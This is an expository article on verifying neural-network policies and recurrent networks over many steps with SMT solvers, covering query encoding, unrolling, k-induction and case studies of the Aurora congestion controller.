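# Verifying reinforcement learning agents and recurrent networks over many steps with SMT solvers

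## Policies, transition systems and verification queries

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained network never produces certain outputs. While a test runs the network on one input, a verifier checks a whole range of inputs together, even an infinite one, and produces either a proof or a concrete input that leads to a forbidden output. Most of the field's work concerns a single application of a network, such as labelling one image. But many networks run repeatedly, such as those that choose a robot's successive actions or process a speech recording piece by piece. Such a system can go wrong over a sequence of steps even if each step looks acceptable. To find or rule out these faults, researchers combine network verifiers with model checking, an older set of methods for analysing systems that move from state to state.

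### Networks that run in a loop

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights, a vector of constants called biases and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the biases and applies the function to the result. The relevant activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Both pieces of this function are linear, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output follows a single linear formula within each one.

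Even a tiny network of this kind can do well on several test inputs and fail on another. Bollig gives one with two inputs and three ReLUs that computes exactly the larger of its inputs, and then changes the weights to less round values. The altered network outputs 3.049 on the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 on 4 and 9, and 92.79 on 4 and 93, so it looks like a fair approximation of the maximum. On −5 and −5, however, all three ReLUs output 0, so the network outputs its final bias, 0.07, instead of −5.

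In reinforcement learning, a network receives an observation describing its environment at each time step, selects an action and obtains a numerical reward. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The resulting function from observations to actions is the policy. After training, the weights stay fixed and the policy runs in a loop, where it selects an action, the environment reacts, and the policy receives the next observation. Some policies output probabilities and draw the action at random. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) excludes these and presents whiRL, a tool for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action for the same input.

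A recurrent network has memory units, which store the values of its hidden neurons and add them, multiplied by weights, to the sums computed at the next time step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives an example with one input, one hidden ReLU and one memory unit that starts at 0. At every step the neuron computes max(0, memory + input), and the network outputs that value. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. If −1 had come first, it would have given 0 instead of 1. A policy without memory units also depends on its past, but through the environment, because its earlier actions affect its later inputs.

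### Queries and their answers

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. The verifier checks whether there is an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. By convention, Q describes the unwanted outputs, so it is the negation of the property one hopes to prove. If such an x exists, the verifier returns SAT (for "satisfiable") and the x it found. If none exists, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds for every input that P allows.

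Jacoby and colleagues also provide a feed-forward network small enough to compute by hand. It has one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output y:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = h₁ + 2h₂

For x = 4, h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 0, so y = 4. For x = −10, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 10, so y = 20. Suppose the requirement is that y stays below 20 whenever x is at most 5. In the query, P is then x ≤ 5 and Q is y ≥ 20. The answer is SAT, and x = −10 is a counterexample.

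Suppose P is narrowed to −5 ≤ x ≤ 5 and Q stays the same. If x is positive or zero, y equals x and is at most 5. If x is negative, y equals −2x and is at most 10. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many permitted inputs, and y never reaches 20 in either, so the answer is UNSAT.

### What the solver does

Those two lines used case choices and, within each case, linear arithmetic. A linear programming solver can do only the arithmetic. It finds values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, or reports that there are none. It cannot handle a constraint such as "either x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x, or x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0". Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can handle such either-or constraints. They pick a case, check whether the resulting inequalities are consistent, and try another case if they are not. In a ReLU network, each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive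 (it outputs 0), so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations.

A solver usually needs to check only a few of these combinations. If x lies between 1 and 5 in the small network above, h₁ must be active and h₂ inactive, so only one combination is possible. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver designed to avoid unnecessary case splits. It tightens the bounds on every neuron during the search, temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, and splits a ReLU into cases only after repeated attempts to repair it have failed. The paper compares Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Within four hours per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

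The problem is still hard in the worst case because it is NP-complete. A correct guess is quick to check, but every known algorithm can need exponential time to find one. Katz and colleagues gave the original proof, which had gaps. They guessed an input and checked it by running it through the network, but didn't show that such an input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this by guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive, which leaves an ordinary linear program. They also showed that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is still NP-complete with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers at most four neurons wide. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time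 algorithm.

Most of the multi-step work uses Marabou, which began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the later version. It splits cases on ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions, and at each new point in the search it recomputes bounds through the layers to settle more neurons without splitting. After an UNSAT answer, it can produce a certificate for a separate program to check. Users can add linear constraints between any of the variables, including the output of one network and the input of another, which makes it convenient for queries about several steps. Marabou came second in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition, and Marabou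 was not among the thirteen tools that took part. Marabou is still being developed, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) extends it to reuse contradictions it has already found in related queries.

### From single answers to runs

A query about one application of a network cannot describe what happens at later steps. Model checking describes them with a transition system, which *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) defines as ⟨S, I, T⟩. S is the set of states, I is the set of initial states within S, and T is the transition relation, the set of pairs (x, x′) for which the system can move from x to x′ in one step. A run is a sequence of states that starts in I and in which every consecutive pair is in T.

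The running example is Aurora, a learned congestion controller. Congestion control sets how fast a sender puts data on the Internet. Sending too fast makes packets queue up or get lost, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora's network takes in recent statistics on delay and loss, and its output raises, holds or lowers the sending rate. A state consists of a possible input to the network and the resulting output. Every state is an initial state, since a congestion controller should recover from any situation. The transition relation T links a state to each state that can follow once the sender has acted and the traffic has responded. Although the policy is deterministic, a state usually has many successors because the traffic can respond in different ways.

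Properties of runs come in two kinds. A safety property requires that a run never reach a bad state, so a finite run that ends in one refutes it. For example, a safety property for a congestion controller could require the sender to lower its rate whenever the recent history includes heavy packet loss. A bad state is then one with heavy loss in its history and an output that holds or raises the rate.

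A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For example, if conditions stay excellent, with no loss and almost no delay, the controller should eventually raise its rate. Holding the rate for any finite number of steps doesn't violate this property, so only an infinite run can refute it. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore look for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, because the system could repeat that loop forever. A run can also continue forever without repeating a state, and a search over a fixed number of steps will miss it. Amir and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires good states to keep recurring throughout the run.

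When every state is initial, as with Aurora, a single-step check is enough to verify a safety property about one decision. Single-step checks are not enough when the order of events matters, because each action changes the next input. For example, the output of the small network from before provably cannot reach 20 on inputs between −5 and 5. But suppose that in its environment, each output y makes the next input −y. A run that starts at −5 produces 10, so the next input is −10, which is outside the range the proof covers, and the next output is 20.

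Checking every possible input instead would avoid the gap, but it would also flag violations on inputs that no run produces, and it still would not establish liveness. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a ReLU network that runs on its own output ever reaches a given region, even when its layers are only four neurons wide. In practice, one either fixes the number of steps and joins that many copies of the network into one query, or looks for an argument that covers all steps. The competition's standard query format could not express several applications of the same network until *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026).

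### Why computer networks came first

Eliyahu and colleagues chose controllers for computer networks and computing clusters as their test cases, largely because verifying them looked feasible. Aurora has 48 neurons. DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a cluster, has 20, and Pensieve, which picks the resolution of streamed video, has 384. The largest system in their survey, a database optimiser, has about 1,500. Verifiers of the time could handle tens of thousands of neurons at most, and then mainly for questions about small changes to one input. The small size of these controllers therefore left some room to verify them over several steps.

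The inputs mattered as much as the size of the networks. Engineers had chosen the inputs by hand, and each is interpretable, so "excellent network conditions" can be written as a few narrow ranges on delay and loss. Bollig's example of a specification out of reach is a picture of a dog, which nobody can define with inequalities over pixels. The transition from one input to the next is also fairly easy to specify, since most of a controller's recent history carries over from step to step. DeepRM fits this description least well because, although its network is tiny, its input is a large grid showing the cluster's resources and the waiting jobs.

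Verification was also needed in practice, because developers expected congestion controllers trained on emulated traffic to work on the real Internet, where conditions can differ from anything in training. Good average performance in the emulator is weak evidence of how a controller will perform in such conditions, but a proof over all inputs of a given kind holds regardless of how often those inputs came up in training.

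Network size has since become less of an obstacle for single-step questions. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its benchmarks still included networks for choosing video resolution. But every benchmark in the main track was also available in the older query format, which could not express repeated applications of a network, so the size of these networks is little evidence of how far multi-step proofs can go.

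## Encoding a run of several steps as one query

A verifier such as Marabou looks for one set of values that satisfies every constraint in a query, and it has no built-in way to represent time. To check a policy over several steps, one can copy its network once per step and add constraints that relate each copy's input to the previous step. A set of values that satisfies this larger query describes a whole run. Researchers call the copying unrolling, and they call the search for violations among runs of limited length bounded model checking. Engineers have used bounded model checking on other kinds of systems since the late 1990s.

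### Verily, the forerunner

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply formal verification to deep reinforcement learning. Their tool, Verily, uses Marabou as its solver. For each state x, they define E(x) as the set of states that can follow x once the policy has acted and the environment has reacted. A run is then a chain of states in which x₂ is in E(x₁), x₃ is in E(x₂), and so on. This workshop paper contains the general formulas for safety and liveness over k states that whiRL later used.

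The experiments needed far less than the formulas allow. In one, Kazak and colleagues tested whether Custard, a learned congestion controller from the group that built Aurora, could get stuck at a rate far below a link's capacity when it was the only sender. They looked for a single state that reproduces itself. In this state, the sending rate has stayed constant over the whole recorded history, packets arrive at the rate they are sent, none are lost, the delay does not change, and the neural network's output leaves the sending rate unchanged. If the link has spare capacity, the next observation is identical, so the neural network repeats its decision forever. The query allowed any sending rate from 0 to 10⁹ megabits per second and any latency up to 100 milliseconds. Verily found no such state, even when the received rate could differ slightly from the sending rate.

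Formally, this is a run of two states, x₁ and x₂, with x₂ = x₁. A second copy of the network would only repeat the computation of the first, so one copy is enough. The result rules out staying in the same state at a low rate, but not alternating between two low rates, which would take two different states. The paper's safety checks, on the job scheduler DeepRM and the video streamer Pensieve, also concerned single decisions, such as whether DeepRM ever keeps a job waiting while the cluster is idle. Eliyahu and colleagues, who include three of Verily's four authors, later wrote that these properties "boil down to traditional one-shot DNN verification". Their own tool, whiRL, does unroll the network.

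### From one network to k copies

A whiRL user supplies six things:

- the policy network, as a TensorFlow file
- a lower and an upper bound for each of its inputs, which together define the state space S
- the condition I that describes the initial states
- the transition relation T, as a set of constraints between a state, the network's output and the next state
- a condition B for bad states (to check safety) or G for good states (to check liveness)
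- the number k

Here k counts states, so a run with k = 3 has two transitions.

whiRL builds one large network N′ from k copies of the policy N. The copies have the same weights and are not connected to each other. N′ has k times as many inputs as N, and copy i takes the state xᵢ and produces the output yᵢ = N(xᵢ). The input condition P requires x₁ to be an initial state and each later state to be a possible successor of the one before. Since the successor depends on the action, P has to constrain outputs as well as inputs, which Marabou and many other verifiers allow. The output condition Q describes the violation. The verifier handles N′, P and Q like any other query. If the answer is SAT, whiRL returns the run it found. If it is UNSAT, no run of k states contains a violation.

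A small example shows all the parts. Let the policy be N(x) = 1 + 5·ReLU(1 − x), and let its output become the next state. States lie between 0 and 10, initial states lie between 1 and 2, and a state is bad if it is 5 or more. For k = 3, the query has three states x₁, x₂ and x₃, and each copy of the network has one hidden neuron hᵢ and one output yᵢ. The verifier has to satisfy all of the following at once:

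- **Network copies:** hᵢ = max(0, 1 − xᵢ) and yᵢ = 1 + 5hᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3
- **State space:** 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 10, for i = 1, 2, 3
- **Initial state:** 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2
- **Transitions:** x₂ = y₁ and x₃ = y₂
- **Violation:** x₁ ≥ 5 or x₂ ≥ 5 or x₃ ≥ 5

The query is UNSAT. Because x₁ is at least 1, the value 1 − x₁ is at most 0, so h₁ = 0 and y₁ = 1. The first transition then gives x₂ = 1. The second copy receives 1, so h₂ = 0, y₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1. The first state is at most 2 and the other two are exactly 1, so none reaches 5. The bounds alone determine which case each of the three ReLUs is in, so the solver never has to split cases.

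The third copy's output doesn't matter here, because "bad" is a condition on the state alone. In most of the practical properties, such as Aurora's rule about packet loss, whether a state is bad depends on both an input and an output, so the last copy's output matters too.

Checking one step at a time would have given a different answer. If x can be any state from 0 to 10, the network produces bad successors, since N(0) = 6 and every x up to 0.2 leads to 5 or more. But no run from an initial state reaches 0.2 or below. The unrolled query excludes these states only because its constraints carry the initial condition from copy to copy.

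The query covers only three states, so it doesn't prove that this system stays at 1 forever, though that is easy to see by hand. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time permits, since each extra step adds another copy of the network and makes the query harder. Proofs for runs of unlimited length need a further argument, which Amir and colleagues later added for Aurora.

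### Safety, liveness and bounded liveness

The general formulas use ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". In each case the verifier looks for states x₁, …, xₖ that make the formula true. For safety, the formula is

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

The formula is true when the first state is initial, each later state can follow the one before it, and at least one state is bad. The worked example has this form.

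A query for k states normally covers shorter runs as well, because the bad state does not have to come last. However, if a bad state has no successor, for instance because a video has ended, a run that reaches it early cannot be extended to k states, so the query does not cover it. Checking k = 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn covers these runs too.

For liveness, the violation is a loop without any good state:

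I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

The query describes a run that starts in an initial state, follows the transition relation, contains no good state, and ends in a state equal to an earlier one. Suppose a state in the example is good if it is 3 or more. With k = 2, the verifier finds x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so the answer is SAT. The system can stay at 1 indefinitely and never reach a good state.

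The formula misses infinite runs that never repeat a state. For example, a system that starts at 1 and halves its state at every step has the run 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The run never reaches 0, the only good state, so the liveness property is false. But the liveness query is UNSAT for every k because no state repeats.

A more common obstacle is a counter. Pensieve's input includes the number of video segments still to download, which falls by one at each step. No state can recur, however monotonous the policy's behaviour. The same would happen in the example if each state carried a countdown: (1, 9), (1, 8), (1, 7) are three different states, although the system is stuck at 1. For such cases whiRL has a third formula, which drops the loop:

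I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The query describes a run that starts in an initial state, follows the transition relation, and has no good state from number l to number k. The user sets the acceptable delay by choosing l and k. Such a run violates what Eliyahu and colleagues call bounded liveness. Like a safety property, bounded liveness can be refuted by a finite run, although no single state in that run has to be bad.

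If the loop query finds a loop, the system can avoid good states forever, but an UNSAT result doesn't rule out longer loops or runs that never repeat. A violation of bounded liveness proves only that the system can avoid good states up to step k. If that query is UNSAT, every run that lasts k steps reaches a good state by step k.

### Transition relations that allow too much or too little

In the example, the next state was exactly the network's output. Real environments are rarely that simple, and Eliyahu and colleagues describe the transition relation as the hardest component to define. When they could not capture it exactly, they used an over-approximation, which includes every transition that can really happen and perhaps some that cannot.

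Suppose the engineer in the example is unsure how closely the next state follows the output, and lets it differ by up to 1. The two transition constraints become

y₁ − 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ y₁ + 1 and y₂ − 1 ≤ x₃ ≤ y₂ + 1

The rest of the query stays the same, but the answer is now SAT because the run 1, 0, 6 reaches a bad state. From x₁ = 1, the first copy of the network outputs 1, and the relaxed constraint permits x₂ = 0. The second copy then outputs N(0) = 6, which permits the bad state x₃ = 6.

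If the real system still follows the output exactly, this run is spurious. Replaying it shows that N(1) is 1, whereas the run continues with 0. With k = 2 the relaxed query would still have been UNSAT, because x₂ cannot exceed 2. The error grows when the network processes the false state, because below 1 the policy magnifies every error fivefold.

A proof from a permissive relation needs no such replay. With a margin of 0.5 instead of 1, x₂ is at least 0.5, so h₂ is at most 0.5, y₂ is at most 3.5 and x₃ is at most 4. The query is UNSAT. It covers the exact system's single run from each starting point, so the exact system is also safe for three states. The same reasoning works for any over-approximation, because it includes every run of the exact system. A bad run of the over-approximation, however, may not be a run of the exact system.

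In whiRL 2.0, by Amir and colleagues, a user can mark input fields as irrelevant to a property. The tool removes those fields, so each simplified state stands for many original ones. One simplified state can follow another if any original state behind it can follow any original state behind the other. If the simplified query is UNSAT, the property holds for the original system, whatever the ignored fields contain. If the query returns a spurious counterexample, the tool goes back to the full query.

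The opposite mistake, a relation that omits real behaviour, is worse. Suppose the real environment does push the state up or down by as much as 1, but the engineer writes x₂ = y₁ and x₃ = y₂ because the disturbance seemed negligible. The query is still UNSAT, but the run 1, 0, 6 can now happen in the real environment. The verifier's answer is correct for the constraints it received but guarantees nothing about the real system. With such a relation, only counterexamples can be trusted, and only if every step in them is possible in the real system.

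The bounds on the state space can cause the same problem. If the engineer had limited states to the range from 0 to 4, no state could satisfy x ≥ 5, and every policy would pass. An engineer can catch the crudest of these errors, constraints that allow no run at all, by removing the violation from the query and checking that the rest is SAT. This check would not detect the error in the example, because the range from 0 to 4 still allows runs.

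The verifier cannot determine whether a relation omits something real about the environment. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list this as an open problem. They note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while deployed systems face disturbances and changing conditions.

### How sliding windows tie the inputs together

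Part of the transition relation is often known exactly, even if the environment is unpredictable. Many controllers read a sliding window of the last few observations. At each step the newest observation enters the window and the oldest drops out. If the policy in the example read the last three values instead of one, the state (a, b, c) could only lead to a state of the form (b, c, d), where the environment determines d.

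Without these equalities, the verifier could assign the window (1, 1, 1) to the first step and (9, 9, 9) to the second, changing the system's history between steps. The query would still be an over-approximation, so any proof would remain valid, but the query would allow many spurious runs. With the equalities, the k copies of the network share most of their inputs.

In whiRL's version of Aurora, the window holds ten entries of three statistics each, so one copy of the network has 30 inputs and five copies have 150. The sliding-window constraint reduces this to 42, because the first state contributes 30 numbers and each of the other four adds only three new ones. Eliyahu et al. and Amir et al. both credit the constraint with reducing the space that the verifier has to search.

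Windows also restrict what a loop can look like. If a system alternates between two states, its observations must alternate too, so the window is (a, b, a, b, …) at one step and (b, a, b, a, …) at the next. For a loop of three states, the window starts as (a, b, c, a, b, c, …). A search for short loops therefore involves only a few distinct observations, however long the window is. Verily's query about Custard is the simplest case, a loop of one state, in which all entries of the history are equal.

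### Why the constraints have to be piecewise linear

The verifier treats the conditions I, T, B and G the same way as the network, so they too must reduce to linear inequalities once it has split the cases. The margin in the example is two linear inequalities. A rule such as "if the output is positive, the next state is no smaller than this one" splits into two linear cases. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore advise users to write all four conditions as linear or piecewise-linear constraints joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies".

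A Marabou query cannot express the product of two unknowns. Pensieve's window contains the download time of each recent video segment and its throughput (the speed at which it arrived), and the product of the two should equal the segment's size. Kazak and colleagues therefore fixed the download times to particular values, confined the throughputs to a range realistic for those values, and repeated this for 160 different choices. Verily found counterexamples to both properties they tested. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but if all 160 queries had been UNSAT, the result would have proved nothing about the download times the queries left out.

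The network has to be piecewise linear too. Custard originally used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, as its activation function. Kazak and colleagues trained and verified a similar network that used ReLUs instead. Its average reward was similar to the original's, but the two networks may still give different outputs for some inputs, so the verification result applies only to the ReLU network.

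The same substitution is possible for the environment. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition that concerns the stability of a small drone. Its proposers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate the drone's motion and used it in place of the physical equations. Policy and environment are then both piecewise linear, and a standard verifier can handle them together. The learned model will be slightly too high in some places and slightly too low in others, so it is not automatically an over-approximation. To carry a proof over to the physical equations, one would need to bound the model's error and include a margin of at least that size in the transition relation, as in the example.

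This restriction has loosened since whiRL appeared. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, supports hyperbolic tangents, sigmoids and trigonometric functions, and that the newest query format allows non-linear operations in the conditions. One of the competition's secondary benchmarks, on non-linear adaptive cruise control, was available only in that format.

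### Writing such queries today

In whiRL, the user states the transition relation as constraints between variables, and the tool copies the network for each step. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) built on this method in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* and added a small language for it, DRLP. In a DRLP script, x[i] and y[i] stand for the input and output at step i. One block holds the assumptions, which include the transitions, and a second holds the expected behaviour. A loop over i writes out the transitions for any number of steps k, so the user can change the horizon by changing one number.

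Such an encoding is easy to get wrong. Their sample script for liveness requires the last state to differ from all earlier ones, whereas whiRL's liveness formula requires it to equal one of them. As printed, the script therefore excludes the loops that would prove a liveness violation. In the worked example, it would miss the run that stays at 1 forever.

The standard query format, VNN-LIB, could not represent several copies of a network separately until version 2.0. Users had to merge the copies into one model file, much as whiRL does. *VNN-LIB 2.0* lists two drawbacks of this. The merged file does not record that its parts are copies of one network, so the verifier cannot reuse results about one copy for another. The merged file also differs from the one the deployed system runs. In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks, mark one as equal to another, and express the transitions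 as ordinary constraints between their inputs and outputs. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools in the 2026 competition could read most queries in the new format and fell back on the old version for constructs they did not support.

Despite the shared format, Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. Their own comparison of verifiers on reinforcement learning policies covers only questions about single decisions. The evidence on how well unrolling works therefore comes from individual case studies, whose authors each wrote their own transition relation.

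## Aurora: proving properties of a learned congestion controller

An unrolled query covers a fixed number of steps, but a congestion controller keeps adjusting the sending rate for as long as the connection stays open. Two studies by overlapping teams addressed this problem for Aurora. whiRL searched for violations over at most ten states, and its successor, whiRL 2.0, proved two properties for runs of any length. One of these proofs conflicts with a violation that whiRL had found, and the published material does not resolve this.

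### What Aurora observes and does

Aurora's 30 inputs are three statistics for each of its last ten rate decisions. The latency gradient indicates whether packet delays are growing or shrinking. The latency ratio is the average delay after the decision divided by the lowest delay measured so far. The sending ratio is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they reach the receiver. Neither ratio can fall below 1. On a link with spare capacity, the gradient stays near 0 and both ratios stay near 1.

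The network has a single output, a, which determines the next sending rate. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the paper that introduced Aurora, gives the rule:

- if a ≥ 0, new rate = old rate × (1 + 0.025a)
- if a < 0, new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − 0.025a)

An output of 2 raises the sending rate by 5%, an output of −2 divides it by 1.05, and an output of 0 leaves it unchanged. The properties that whiRL checks depend only on the output's sign.

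Aurora's training rewards throughput and penalizes loss and delay. According to *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), Aurora is trained on simple networks with one sender, one receiver and one link, whose bandwidth, delay, loss rate and buffer size vary. Real connections usually share their links with others.

Neither verification study used the original network. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs and retrained it. Amir and colleagues describe a network with one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs.

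### Four properties over at most ten states

Eliyahu and colleagues formulated four properties. In all of them, every latency gradient in the window lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and every latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01, so delays are steady and close to their minimum. The properties differ in the sending ratio and in the output they forbid.

| Property | Kind | All ten sending ratios | Unwanted output | Result of the bounded search |
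|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual change | liveness | exactly 1 | 0 | no violation for k up to 10 |
| Eventual increase | liveness | exactly 1 | 0 or negative | violated at k = 2 |
| Next-step decrease | safety | 2 or more | 0 or positive | violated at k = 1 |
| Eventual decrease | liveness | 2 or more | 0 or positive | no violation for k up to 8 |

A sending ratio of exactly 1 means no packets are lost, so the conditions are excellent. A ratio of 2 or more means heavy loss. Heavy loss and low delay can occur together if the routers along the path have shallow buffers, because routers with little room to queue packets drop the excess instead of delaying it.

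For the three liveness properties, a state is non-good if it meets all the conditions in the property's row, including the unwanted output. Every other state counts as good, even if only one of its ten entries lies outside the stated range.

The violation of next-step decrease is a single state in which packet loss is high and fluctuating, yet the network outputs 0, so Aurora holds its rate. In the violation of eventual increase, conditions stay excellent, but Aurora repeatedly lowers its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. The run forms a loop even though the rate falls, because the rate is not one of the network's inputs and the same observations can recur as the sender slows down. If the output were −2 at every step, the rate would halve within 15 steps. The run is physically plausible, since a link with spare capacity stays uncongested when the sender slows down.

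Eventual change is a much weaker requirement than eventual increase, because it rules out only a sender that keeps exactly the same rate forever. A controller that lowered its rate at every step under excellent conditions would satisfy it, and an output of 0.001 is enough. The search refuted eventual increase but found no counterexample to eventual change, and these results are consistent.

For eventual decrease, the search took hours at k = 7 and k = 8 and exceeded its 24-hour limit at k = 9 and k = 10, so it remained unknown whether Aurora could get stuck in a longer loop.

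Eliyahu and colleagues also checked Aurora at intermediate stages of its training, which lasted seven episodes. After the first episode, the network satisfied eventual change and eventual decrease up to the numbers of steps tested. It did not satisfy the other two properties at any stage. The researchers suspect that the reward function penalizes certain situations so heavily that the network learns to avoid them early, while further training does little to improve its behavior in other situations. If so, more of the same training would not fix the other two properties, and a different reward function or a hand-written rule that overrides the network would be needed.

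### k-induction

To cover runs of any length, Amir and colleagues added k-induction to whiRL 2.0. For a safety property, this method needs two queries.

The base case is the bounded query from the previous section. It looks for a run of k states that starts in an initial state and contains a bad one. The step query drops the initial condition and looks for k acceptable states in a row followed by a bad one:

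T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

If both queries are UNSAT, no run of any length reaches a bad state. Suppose some run did, and take its first bad state. This state cannot be among the first k, because the base case is UNSAT, so at least k acceptable states come before it. The last k of these, followed by the bad state, would satisfy the step query, but that query is UNSAT. With k = 1, this is ordinary mathematical induction.

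If the base case is SAT, the solver has found a violation, provided that the transition relation is exact. A SAT answer to the step query is inconclusive, because x₁ can be any state, including one that no run reaches. Raising k can eliminate counterexamples that start from unreachable states, because more acceptable states must then precede the bad one.

The example from the previous section illustrates this. Its policy is N(x) = 1 + 5·ReLU(1 − x), initial states lie between 1 and 2, and a state is bad if its value is 5 or more. Bounded search proved the system safe for only three states.

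With k = 1, the step query checks whether an acceptable state can be followed by a bad one. It is SAT because the state 0 is acceptable and leads to 6, which is bad. No run contains 0 or any of the other states up to 0.2 that lead to a bad one, but the query does not restrict the first state to those that occur in runs.

With k = 2, the query is satisfiable only if two acceptable states x₁ and x₂ can be followed by a bad state x₃. The policy's output is never below 1, so x₂ is at least 1, whatever x₁ is. The ReLU in the second copy of the network then outputs 0, so x₃ equals 1, which is not a bad state, and the query is UNSAT. In the base case, x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ equals 1, so neither is bad. Together, these two results prove that the system never reaches a bad state in any number of steps. The states from 0 to 0.2 no longer give a counterexample because no state leads to them.

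### k-induction for liveness

For liveness, a single query is enough:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The query searches for k consecutive non-good states, starting from any state. If none exist, any k consecutive states in an infinite run include a good state, so good states recur forever. The proof needs no separate base case because the query already covers sequences that begin in an initial state.

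Suppose a state in the example is good if it is at most 1. With k = 1 the query is SAT, since the state 2 is not good. With k = 2 it is UNSAT, because any x₁ above 1 leads to x₂ = 1, which is good. The system therefore never has two consecutive states above 1.

A proof of this kind establishes more than liveness, because it shows that every run reaches a good state within a fixed number of steps, k. The method can therefore fail on a system that satisfies liveness but has no such bound. Consider a countdown that can start from any whole number and falls by 1 until it reaches the good state 0. Every run reaches 0, but no single k works for all of them, since a run that starts at n needs n steps.

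### Alternating between the two searches

Whoever checks a new property does not know in advance whether to look for a violation or for a proof. whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two, starting with k = 1:

1. It runs the bounded search for k states. If the answer is SAT, it has found a violation and stops.
2. If the answer is UNSAT, it runs the k-induction query. If this is also UNSAT, it has proved the property and stops.
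3. If the k-induction query is SAT, it raises k by 1 and returns to the bounded search, unless it has run out of time.

For a safety property, the bounded search also serves as the base case of the induction, so the tool does no extra work for the base case. In the safety example above, the bounded search finds no violation at k = 1, but the step query returns the false alarm at 0. At k = 2 both queries are UNSAT, which proves the property, and the tool stops.

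The procedure does not always end. In the earlier example of a system that halves its state at every step, the bounded search never finds a loop. The k-induction query never becomes UNSAT either, because non-good sequences of every length exist, so the tool would keep raising k until it ran out of time.

### When no k is enough

A system can also be safe without k-induction being able to prove it. Let the policy be N(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 2), and let its output again become the next state. States can be any number from 0 upwards, initial states lie between 0 and 1, and a state is bad if it is 5 or more. Every run is safe, because the policy outputs 0 from any initial state and the state then stays at 0.

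The step query is nevertheless SAT for every k. Above 2, the next state is 2x − 4, and its distance from 4 is twice the distance of x from 4:

(2x − 4) − 4 = 2(x − 4)

The state 4 therefore leads back to itself, while any excess over 4 doubles at each step. For k = 3, the verifier can choose 4.125, 4.25 and 4.5, which are all acceptable, and the next state is 5, which is bad. In general, starting at 4 + 1/2ᵏ gives k acceptable states and then a bad one, so increasing k does not remove the false alarm. Requiring all the states to be different, a common refinement of k-induction, would not help because they already are.

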